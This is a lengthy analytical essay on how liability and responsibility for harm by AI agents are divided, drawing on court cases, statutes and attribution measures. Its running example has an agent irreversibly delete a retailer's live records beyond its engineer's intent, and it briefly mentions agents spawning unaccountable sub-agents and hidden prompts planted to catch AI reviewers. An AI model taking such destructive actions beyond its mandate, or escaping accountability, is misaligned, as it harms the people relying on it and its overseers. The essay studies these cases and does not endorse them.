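Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much a person typically adds to decisions made jointly with a machine. They use entropy (H), the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If Z is the final action and Y is everything the automation observed, concluded and recommended, the human share is H(Z|Y)/H(Z). This is the fraction of the uncertainty about the action that remains once Y is known.

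Suppose an agent recommends going ahead with half of all plans and stopping the other half. An engineer who always follows the recommendation has a share of zero. One who overrules it at random once in 100 plans has a share of 8 per cent, and one who does so once in ten has 47 per cent. An engineer who ignores the agent and tosses a coin has 100 per cent. The measure captures influence, which can be useless or harmful.

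Douer and Meyer applied it to a weapon that selects targets but leaves the decision to an operator. They assumed an ideal operator, who knows how good the automation is and relies on it accordingly. If the automation is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. The share rises again if the operator and the designers disagree strongly about how serious mistakes are, because the operator then has reason to distrust the recommendations. In some cases, the share is the same whether the operator has to approve each attack or only has the power to stop it. This distinction also made little difference to onlookers who judged the nurse in the hospital experiments.

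Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a person in the loop may satisfy a regulation without giving that person any real effect on the outcome, and may expose them to unjustified liability. They are right that a company should check for this before it assigns the job. After an accident, a low share is harder to interpret. It suggests a moral crumple zone if no engineer could have judged the agent's plans, but an inattentive engineer if a competent one would have rejected several of them. The measure is also an average over many decisions, and it ignores how much time the person had for each.

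People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow the calculation to some extent. In the experiments in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), participants felt more responsible when their calculated share was larger. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) offers a similar measure for credit, defining the human contribution to a text as the proportion of its information that comes from the person's input. A detailed prompt would generally earn a larger share than a vague one, regardless of the quality of the details.

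### Harm that nobody could have prevented

Sometimes even careful people can only make a harm less likely. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to the probability of harm instead of its size. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. If they brake, the first has a 20 per cent chance of failing to stop and the second has a 60 per cent chance. They crash only if neither stops.

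Neither car brakes, so a crash is certain. The chance of a crash would have been 0.6 if only the second car had braked, 0.2 if only the first had, and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both had. Braking by the first car would have cut the risk by 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if the second had also braked, and by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it had not. The first car's share of the blame is the average of these two reductions, 0.64. The second car's share, calculated the same way, is 0.24. The first bears more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping. The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither car, since they could not have removed that risk at the junction. If both had braked and crashed anyway, each would have had a share of zero.

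This measures something like Matthias's responsibility gap, but only for the parties in the calculation. Someone outside it, such as whoever sent two cars out in the snow, might be responsible for the 0.12. Mu and Najib do not claim to have formalised moral responsibility. They assume that everyone whose conduct is varied would have done whatever made the harm least likely, which is a stricter standard than ordinary care.

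### Who supplies the numbers?

Triantafyllou and colleagues likewise compare what people did with the best they could have done. An investigator would more reasonably compare it with due care, but someone would then have to decide what due care required. Suppose the engineer's job was to spend ten minutes on a summary of each plan, and the summary did not mention live records. Then the engineer did nothing wrong, and the loss divides into $550,000 for the deployer and $350,000 for the developer. This division assumes that ten minutes was enough, which the formula cannot determine.

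The shares depend on the list of parties as well. If the investigators treated the retailer and its engineer as one party, the developer's share would also be $350,000 instead of $317,000, so the developer has a reason to want the engineer listed separately. Longer lists also require more guesswork, because the investigators need to estimate the loss for every possible group of parties. Three parties form eight groups, counting the empty one, and ten form 1,024.

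*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) shows how blame can be misassigned when a calculation leaves out a cause. The study simulated payment systems in which messages arrived late, twice or not at all, and programs had to decide what to do about each payment. In one case, a program never received the message that a customer had paid, and the merchant lost $28. A method that could examine only the program's own decisions attributed the loss to its failure to ship the goods at once. The Shapley value, applied to the messages as well as the decisions, assigned $14 to the missing message and $14 to another that had arrived out of order. Across all the test cases in which faulty messages had caused the loss, the method restricted to decisions wrongly attributed $114,383 in losses to the programs.

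Sharma used simple programs that always behave the same way, so every "what if" question had an exact answer. Even then, the Shapley calculation took an average of 280 replays per case, while finding the smallest set of messages to repair took 2.3. An engineer who only wants to fix the system doesn't need shares of blame. People's conduct can't be replayed, so the figure for what a careful reviewer would have caught is an expert's opinion.

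The investigators could also count the agent itself as a party. There would have been no loss without its mistake, just as there would have been none without the deployer's, so the Shapley value treats the two alike and gives each $300,000. The agent cannot pay, and somebody has to take over its share. In thousands of dollars, the possibilities include:

| Treatment of the agent | Deployer | Developer | Reviewer |
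|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted as a party | 467 | 317 | 117 |
| Its share goes to the developer | 300 | 517 | 83 |
| Its share goes to the deployer | 600 | 217 | 83 |
| The others divide its share in proportion to their own | 450 | 325 | 125 |

The mock jurors who had to reassign an AI's share of fault chose between similar options and disagreed. In this table, the choice changes what the developer owes by as much as $300,000, although every row uses the same facts and estimates.

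## How do courts and statutes divide liability among several parties?

Courts divided losses among wrongdoers long before anyone proposed using the Shapley value to do so. Under comparative fault, a judge or jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, based on how far it fell short of reasonable care and how much that contributed to the harm. Who pays also depends on other rules, which vary between countries and American states, and on which parties have money.

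### When one party cannot pay

Suppose the deleted customer records belonged to a wholesaler that had hired the retailer to run its online shop. The wholesaler, which did nothing wrong, loses $900,000 and sues. The court assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the retailer, 35 per cent to the agent's developer and 15 per cent to the engineer, who we assume for now is a freelance contractor. Their shares of the loss are $450,000, $315,000 and $135,000. But the developer is a start-up that has gone bankrupt and has no insurance.

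Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the wholesaler collects $585,000 and has to absorb the rest. Under joint and several liability, each party owes the wholesaler the full $900,000, and the wholesaler can collect it from whoever has the money. Whoever pays can then bring a claim for contribution, which recovers the other wrongdoers' shares from them. A contribution claim against a bankrupt company is worth nothing, so the payer is stuck with the developer's share unless the court spreads it among the parties who can still pay. In thousands of dollars, the results are:

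| Rule | Wholesaler bears | Retailer bears | Engineer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 315 | 450 | 135 |
| Joint and several, wholesaler collects from the retailer | 0 | 765 | 135 |
| Joint and several, wholesaler collects from the engineer | 0 | 450 | 450 |
| Joint and several, court spreads the shortfall by fault | 0 | 692 | 208 |

Critics of joint and several liability usually object to results like the one in the third row, where someone 15 per cent at fault bears half the loss. The usual objection to the alternative is the result in the first row, where a blameless victim bears a third of the loss. Spreading the shortfall seems the fairest of the four, although the engineer still pays more than the court thought they deserved.

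Many American states have compromised. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the full amount only if it was more than 50 per cent at fault. In Iowa, 50 per cent is enough, but only for financial losses. Our retailer was exactly 50 per cent at fault, so it would owe $450,000 in Texas and up to $900,000 in Iowa. As with screen credits, the outcome can depend heavily on which side of the threshold an estimate falls.

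Comparative fault also applies to victims. In the original case, the retailer lost its own records and might sue the developer. If the engineer is an employee, the engineer's fault counts as the retailer's, which makes the retailer 65 per cent at fault. In states with "pure" comparative fault, the retailer could recover 35 per cent of its losses from the developer. Most states bar claims by victims whose fault reaches one half or, in some states, exceeds it, so the retailer would recover nothing there. A few states keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which almost any fault by the victim defeats the claim.

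### Why the employer usually pays

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes while doing the job, even if the employer was careful. If the wholesaler sues and the engineer is the retailer's employee, the retailer is liable for 65 per cent of the loss, or $585,000. The wholesaler could usually also sue the engineer personally, but has little reason to when the employer has more money and probably insurance. Employers can sometimes recover such payments from the employee, but they rarely try.

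The engineer therefore has less to fear from having to pay compensation than from discipline, prosecution, professional sanctions and harm to their reputation. Prosecutors charged Uber's safety driver and not the company, and judges have punished lawyers for signing court filings that contained AI errors. Vicarious liability doesn't protect employees from any of these consequences. Dividing fault by percentage doesn't help them much either, because an employer either dismisses someone or doesn't, so whether an employee is found at fault usually matters more than how large their share is.

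In *AI and Liability*, the security researcher Schneier (2026) wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hired human writers would be liable for their inaccuracies, so he sees no reason to excuse one that uses AI. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* also favours agency law, the existing rules for people who act on behalf of others. It argues that courts should update those rules case by case because nobody can design a complete scheme in advance.

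The analogy with employees is imperfect because vicarious liability normally requires that the employee committed a legal wrong, and an AI can't commit one because it is not a legal person. A court could instead ask whether the act would have been careless if a human database administrator had done it. If so, the retailer would pay for the deletion even if all its managers had been careful. That would help the wholesaler, but it wouldn't determine how much the developer owed the retailer.

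Agency law can also apply to the company that supplied the software. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), a court let discrimination claims against the HR software company Workday proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. The ruling didn't establish that Workday was liable.

### Benavides v. Tesla

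In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it, went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. But as Expert Institute reports, he was also pressing the accelerator, which disabled the cruise control's braking.

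The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. Tesla blamed McGee. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*.

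The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million. Tesla owed only its 33 per cent share, or $42.57 million, because Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability. Under that older rule, the plaintiffs could have pursued Tesla for nearly all of the $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are not reduced by the driver's share of the fault. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million in total, almost twice the full compensatory damages.

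The trial judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), which lists the compensatory awards as $19.5 million and $23.1 million after the reduction. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit as pending, and there seems to have been no ruling since.

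In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that braking for hazards outside the lane could have made cars stop for imaginary dangers. They also object that the punitive damages are almost five times the compensatory damages. That ratio counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The ratio to the full $129 million is about 1.6, so the driver's large share of the fault makes Tesla's punishment look more excessive. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three state attorneys general want the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

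After a three-week trial, the jurors did look beyond the driver. But both sides had reasons to present the evidence selectively. The plaintiffs could collect more only by increasing Tesla's share of the blame, and Tesla could reduce its share by blaming the driver, who had already settled. A panel that assigns fault to people outside the case should expect participants to present evidence selectively too, since those people have less reason to dispute the blame.

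The victims here were bystanders, but most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers using it. As Marquette points out, a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would have recovered nothing in most states.

### Defendants who blame the machine

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight for his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because he had not applied before flying. It argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$812.02 in damages and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but few judges would be likely to accept the airline's argument.

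California has since ruled out this defence by statute. AB 316, which the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls "a simple but powerful guardrail", took effect in January 2026. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

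The law's practical effect may be small. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), no defendant was known to have won with the argument the law bars, and plaintiffs still have to prove every part of their case. Two business groups feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, but the enacted text (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*) expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

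The developer of the database agent therefore couldn't argue in a Californian court that the agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which is close to Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. It could also blame the manager who granted the access and the engineer who approved the plan, so AB 316 doesn't stop defendants from making scapegoats of the people closest to the agent.

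A German court went further in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. When people looked up a Munich publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then said the company was known for dubious practices, apparently because the AI had confused it with other firms. None of the linked pages made that connection.

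On 28 May 2026, a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), held Google directly liable for the false statements. It treated the overview as Google's own content because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't usually excuse whoever made it. It added that Google's position might have left the publisher with nobody to sue, since the websites had never made the false claims.

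The ruling is an injunction and awards no damages. Under this branch of German law, the publisher didn't need to prove that Google was at fault, and each violation could cost Google up to €250,000. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that the company will appeal. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) says courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar results under different laws, and expects Germany's Federal Court of Justice to address the question in the Hamm case.

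Google both built and ran the system, so the court did not need to divide liability between a developer and a deployer. The tribunal in Moffatt's case didn't either, because he had sued only the airline. These rulings are good authority for holding a company liable, but they give little guidance on how to divide liability between companies.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive deals more directly with cases where several companies supplied the product. Manufacturers must pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). The directive counts software, including AI, as a product. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable too, even if another firm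 built the model.

If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable, which means the victim can recover the full amount from either one without waiting for them to agree on their shares. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party also contributed to the damage, although the victim's own fault may reduce it.

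Victims must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, courts may presume the defect, the causal link, or both. They can also order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form, which could help someone harmed by an agent whose logs belong to the developer. The Austrian blogger Januschewsky (2026) adds in *Neue Produkthaftung* that manufacturers can also be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update while they still control the software.

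The retailer couldn't use the directive to recover its $900,000. It compensates individuals for injury, property damage and loss of data, but not for damage to data used professionally or for purely financial losses. A customer might have a claim if the agent had deleted their family photographs. The directive also exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and according to heise online's *Update for liability law*, the German draft law keeps this exemption.

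The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than in the original text. Member states have until 9 December to put them into national law, but many will be late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany's new law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, Januschewsky reports. Delays matter to victims because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company and may have to rely on the old national law.

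The Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in other cases. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules to fill the gap. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, however, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers are split.

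### Britain's immunity for the person in the driving seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how a car drives itself, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. The protection applies when regulators have authorised the car to drive itself and its self-driving feature is on. The Act calls this person the "user-in-charge", and they are still responsible for things like insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts. Each authorised car must have a company behind it that answers to the regulator for how it drives.

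The car may prompt the user to take over, but it must give them enough time to prepare. The user's immunity ends when that time runs out. This is much fairer than blaming someone the moment an autopilot disconnects, but it still relies on a person who hasn't been driving to start driving well.

Under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The government plans to bring the full 2024 scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

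The immunity would not have protected McGee or Uber's safety driver, because both cars needed constant human supervision. An engineer who has to approve an agent's plans is in a similar position. A comparable rule for agents would require somebody to certify which tasks an agent can do without supervision, and would require the company behind the agent to accept responsibility for them.

### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

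Three people at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, have proposed sorting agents roughly as medieval English law sorted animals. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes their two tests, which are how dangerous a system is and whether anyone can be held accountable for it:

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
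|---|---|---|
| Low danger | **Pomeranian**, such as a city's chatbot that gives businesses bad advice | **Fox**, such as an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| High danger | **Pit bull**, such as a system that prioritises emergency patients | **Wolf**, such as agents that earn money and create more agents |

Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) compares AI agents to animals that the law has treated differently. Owners pay for the harm done by Pomeranians and pit bulls, and pit bulls need closer regulation. Medieval law largely tolerated foxes, while people hunted wolves. Weinstock says an AI "wolf" could arise when agents delegate to one another through so many layers that nobody can connect the harm to a person. He would prefer to domesticate such agents. For instance, a bank's website could refuse any agent that doesn't identify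 its owner, as a dog's collar does.

This is a sensible way to decide which agents need the most regulation, and the collar would help investigators find someone to sue. But the proposal has no rule for dividing liability among the developer, owner and user of a high-risk agent like the database agent.

The wolf category could also let owners escape liability too easily. Farrar describes the intrusion at Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI clearly owned those models and had lost control of them, as a careless owner loses control of a dog. Weinstock also mentions that AI systems could be given some form of legal personhood so that people could sue them. Unless such a system had money or insurance, this would revive Air Canada's argument and leave the victim with a judgment they couldn't collect.

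### Shifting the bill by contract

Companies often use contracts to decide in advance who will pay if something goes wrong. A disclaimer in the developer's contract may exclude liability, and a cap may limit it. In an indemnity, one party promises to cover the other's liability to outsiders. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client.

Suppose the developer's contract caps its liability to the retailer at one year's fees of $30,000. If the retailer loses its own records and a court finds the developer 35 per cent at fault, the retailer could recover at most $30,000 instead of $315,000. Even without the cap, the retailer might have no claim outside the contract in many American states, because courts often let the contract govern purely financial losses between businesses.

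An indemnity would matter more if the records belonged to the wholesaler. If the developer were solvent and paid its $315,000, a promise to indemnify it would require the retailer to reimburse the developer on top of paying its own $450,000, for a total of $765,000. The retailer would have borne the same amount under joint and several liability if the developer had gone bankrupt.

PYMNTS quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit as warning that such terms "do not bind consumers or regulators". The wholesaler never agreed to the contract either, so it could still sue the developer. The EU directive likewise prevents manufacturers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person.

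An indemnity can be reasonable between two firms that understand the risks. A retailer that indemnifies the vendor of its AI agent, for example, controls the agent's permissions and may get a lower price in return. An indemnity is harder to defend when a small customer has no chance to negotiate and can't see how the agent was tested. Because an indemnity only changes who pays, a panel deciding who was at fault should ignore it.

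### Should careful developers pay too?

Under strict liability, developers would pay for the harm their agents do even if they had been careful. Suppose one type of mistake by an agent costs outsiders $100,000 a year. If a safeguard costs $40,000 and prevents all of it, a developer should install it under either strict liability or a fault rule. But under a fault rule, the victims must prove that leaving it out was careless, which may be hard without access to the developer's tests. If the safeguard costs $150,000, a careful developer won't install it under either rule. The victims then bear the $100,000 loss under a fault rule, while under strict liability the developer pays it and probably raises its prices.

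Strict liability solves much of the problem of responsibility gaps, because victims are compensated even when nobody was careless. It also gives developers a reason to look for cheaper safeguards, and to withdraw an agent if customers won't pay enough to cover the harm it does.

The main objection is that developers don't control how people use their agents. If the developer paid for every deletion, the retailer would have less reason to restrict access to live data. The Chamber's brief in the Tesla case similarly argues that manufacturers who must insure everyone against reckless users will leave out new features, including ones that save lives. The groups that filed the brief represent companies and insurers that would bear much of the cost, but this could still happen, particularly at a start-up that can't buy insurance.

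Product liability is usually not fully strict. The EU directive requires a defect, and Florida's courts ask whether a product was as safe as consumers would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For the database agent, the obvious alternative is a confirmation step, which would be cheap to add but might not have stopped the retailer's engineer.

Fault-based sharing gives everyone a reason to be careful, but it depends on percentages that people assign inconsistently, and when a loss is modest, a legal dispute over them may cost more than the loss itself. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, suggests different rules for different kinds of interaction. Ordinary product law would apply when a person uses the agent only as a tool. When a person and an agent develop a plan together, Yao draws on the law governing people who act in concert. A third category,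 "autonomous drift", covers cases in which the agent departs from what the user wanted. The database case is hard to place because the engineer approved a plan but probably not the deletion of live records.

When a defective agent harms an outsider, I think it is better to hold the companies strictly and jointly liable, then let them recover from each other according to fault. The victim gets paid without having to reconstruct the workflow, and the developer can still recover money from a retailer that was reckless in the access it gave its agent. Sharing by fault is more reasonable between the retailer and the developer because both could have taken precautions and they chose to do business with each other.

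## Should one named person answer for an agent's work?

Even if the law makes companies pay for harm their agents cause, someone inside the company still has to explain what happened and put it right. A common recommendation is to name that person before the agent starts work. The consultancy Bain & Company advises that every action an agent takes must be traceable to the person who authorised it, who is accountable for what the agent does. In the database case, that could mean the engineer, who approved the plan, or the operations manager, who granted the access.

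### Why a name helps

Suppose the wholesaler whose records the agent deleted calls the retailer. The engineer refers the caller to the operations manager, who refers them to the developer, who points to the engineer's approval. All three may be telling the truth. If the retailer has named one person to answer for the agent, the wholesaler needs to call only that person, who has to find out what went wrong, whoever was at fault. Rennie and his colleagues wanted a guarantor to do the same job for a research paper.

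A person named as answerable for an agent's work also has more reason to check it. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports growing evidence that AI makes its users feel less responsible for the consequences of decisions. Naming someone may counteract this, but that evidence doesn't show that it does.

The best argument for naming one person is that, otherwise, several capable people may each assume that another is checking. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), an insurance dispute in federal court, two law firms shared the work for the plaintiff. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief and sent it to K&L Gates without mentioning the AI. K&L Gates put the research into the brief without asking where it came from. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

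The special master, a retired judge handling disputes over evidence for the court, asked the lawyers about two of the citations. The same day, they sent a revised brief that omitted those two but contained about half a dozen other AI errors. A K&L Gates partner later swore that he had "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that someone would check the citations before filing. The Ellis George lawyer admitted that he had neither checked them nor asked anyone else to. The two firms had discussed who would finalise and file the brief, but apparently not who would look up the cases, which would have taken a little over two hours at five minutes each.

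The special master threw out the briefs and ordered the firms to pay $31,100, jointly and severally. He described what each firm had done wrong but didn't divide the fault between them. He also declined to penalise any individual lawyer, calling the affair a "collective debacle". Two solvent firms and full apologies helped the court resolve the matter without holding one person responsible. The client, whom he considered blameless, still lost her chance to get the documents she had requested.

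### Why a name can mislead

SmarterArticles raises the main objection: a company can name a person far more easily than it can organise shared responsibility, and courts, regulators and newspapers look for a name first. The person may have signed off on a system that they didn't design, can't fully inspect and had little power to stop. Naming them would then create a moral crumple zone before any accident has happened.

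The Uber crash illustrates the danger of naming one person. Prosecutors singled out the safety driver, who had no say over how the car braked or how many people were in it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* nevertheless treats the case as one in which nobody could name a single culprit. Naming the driver was easy, but it told the public little about the decisions made at Uber.

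In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group published the views of 29 experts on whether "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". SmarterArticles reports that 55 per cent agreed and 17 per cent strongly agreed, or 21 people in total. One of them, Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore, described the failure he feared as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Five experts disagreed and three were neutral.

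Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that treating agents as decision makers "does not necessarily" make governance fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management took a middle position. She would not treat agents this way for high-stakes decisions, "but for other contexts, it may be just fine". Her distinction is useful because few companies could afford to have a person approve every product description or meeting time, and little would go wrong without that approval.

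The article on the panel recommends both "Name a human accountable for every decision" and "Govern the system, not the agent". The second extends responsibility to the developer, the company that deploys the agent and the people who decided what it would do. SmarterArticles sees a tension between the two, and there is one if "accountable" means "to blame". If it means having to explain and fix what went wrong, one person can do that while several share the fault. The panel's vote doesn't settle whether every decision needs a named person, because somebody could agree that an agent can't be responsible and still prefer to hold a department or a company to account.

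More than one person could answer for an agent's work. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* makes the people who use an agent responsible for its outputs and for overseeing it, and those who build, train or tune the workflow responsible for the agent's accuracy and safeguards. This would divide responsibility for the deleted records more sensibly than Bain's rule does, but it leaves out the operations manager, who neither used the agent nor built it. Somebody would have to assign permissions explicitly.

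### What can the signer do?

Several professions already require a person to sign for work done by other people or by machines. Whether this is fair depends largely on what the signer can do before signing.

American lawyers have a lot of control over what they file. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments. Anyone with access to a legal database can easily check whether a cited case exists, and a lawyer who can't find it can leave it out. A junior lawyer with a tight deadline and an impatient partner has less freedom, but can still usually tell the partner that the case doesn't exist.

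Judges can also give each person a separate penalty. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a lawyer drafted a motion with AI, and two colleagues whose signatures were on it didn't check it. In 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming fined the drafter $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the two colleagues $1,000 each. In December 2025 a federal court in Mississippi ordered a lawyer to pay $4,000 and take a course on AI-generated citations, and ordered his client to pay $1,000. These courts could look at what each person had failed to do and choose a penalty that would discourage it, without having to divide up a total.

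Contributors to Linux, the open-source operating system, have even more control over what they sign. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line that every contribution needs, because the line certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. That person must also review all the AI-generated code and take "full responsibility" for it. The AI tool is credited only in an "Assisted-by" line. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that the policy arrived with Linux 7.0 and kept the existing requirement that a human be accountable.

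A contributor who doesn't understand what an agent has written can choose not to submit it, and the project's maintainers will also examine the code before accepting it. "Full responsibility" is also a lighter burden than it might seem, since the Linux licence disclaims liability for damage. A contributor who submits bad code mostly risks embarrassment and losing the maintainers' trust, while the retailer's engineer could lose a job.

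British banking rules apply the idea to people much higher up. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators struggled to hold senior bankers responsible for decisions that had passed through committees. Since 2016, a bank has had to give regulators a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager, setting out which parts of the business that person answers for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the manager for it only if they show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

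In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the former chief information officer of TSB £81,620 over a 2018 computer migration that had locked many customers out of their accounts. He had not made sure that the supplier was ready to run the new system. He hadn't built the system, but he could have demanded better evidence before the bank switched over, which most people who approve an agent's plans cannot do. The regulators also fined the bank, far more heavily, so having a named manager did not spare the company a penalty.

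Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework specifically for agentic AI in January 2026. Under it, organisations should limit what an agent can reach before they deploy it and decide in advance which actions need human approval, such as irreversible ones. They should also check regularly whether the people giving approval are really exercising oversight, which the rules for lawyers and Linux contributors don't require. Senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users all have duties under the framework, not just the person who approves an action.

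### Who owns a judgement?

A signature doesn't show whether the signer understood the decision. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, the computer scientist Hengzhi Ye argues that asking whether someone used AI doesn't show this either. One reviewer of a research paper may use a chatbot to polish an assessment she reached on her own, while another submits a chatbot's objections that he can't explain. Both would tick the same box on a disclosure form. A detailed log could show that the second reviewer's objections came from the chatbot, but not whether he later thought them through and agreed with them. Ye calls a decision that nobody is prepared to stand behind an "unowned judgment".

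In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML banned AI from one of its two reviewing tracks, used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who broke the ban, and rejected hundreds of submissions over suspicious reviews. The organisers could tell that AI had probably been involved, but not which reviewers could have defended their reviews.

Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints" for the most important decisions. At each one, someone must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for correcting it. In peer review, the checkpoints could include whether the work is new and whether to accept it. Nobody would have to keep a record of every prompt. For the retailer, the obvious checkpoints are what "old" means, which tables the agent may change, and whether to give the final go-ahead.

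It isn't clear that people can pass such a checkpoint honestly. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in analysing cause and effect to study some data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The agent was Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). At each of four steps, the analysis had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The participants, who didn't know this, chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent expected by chance.

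More than half of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But when they had to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent at all. They could explain the decision and endorsed it, so they would probably have passed Ye's first two tests with reasons borrowed from the agent. Borrowed reasons can still be good, and since both options were defensible, the trial doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted a bad argument.

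The timing of a checkpoint matters too. The agent also favoured one of the two final recommendations, again chosen by coin flip, but this had no clear effect on what participants recommended. Its preferences in the four earlier steps predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61 per cent of the time. This result was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that a checkpoint at the end may come after the agent has already determined the outcome. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes the same problem in recruitment, where a person approves a shortlist after the AI has decided who is on it. The retailer would do better to have the engineer define "old" before the agent writes its plan.

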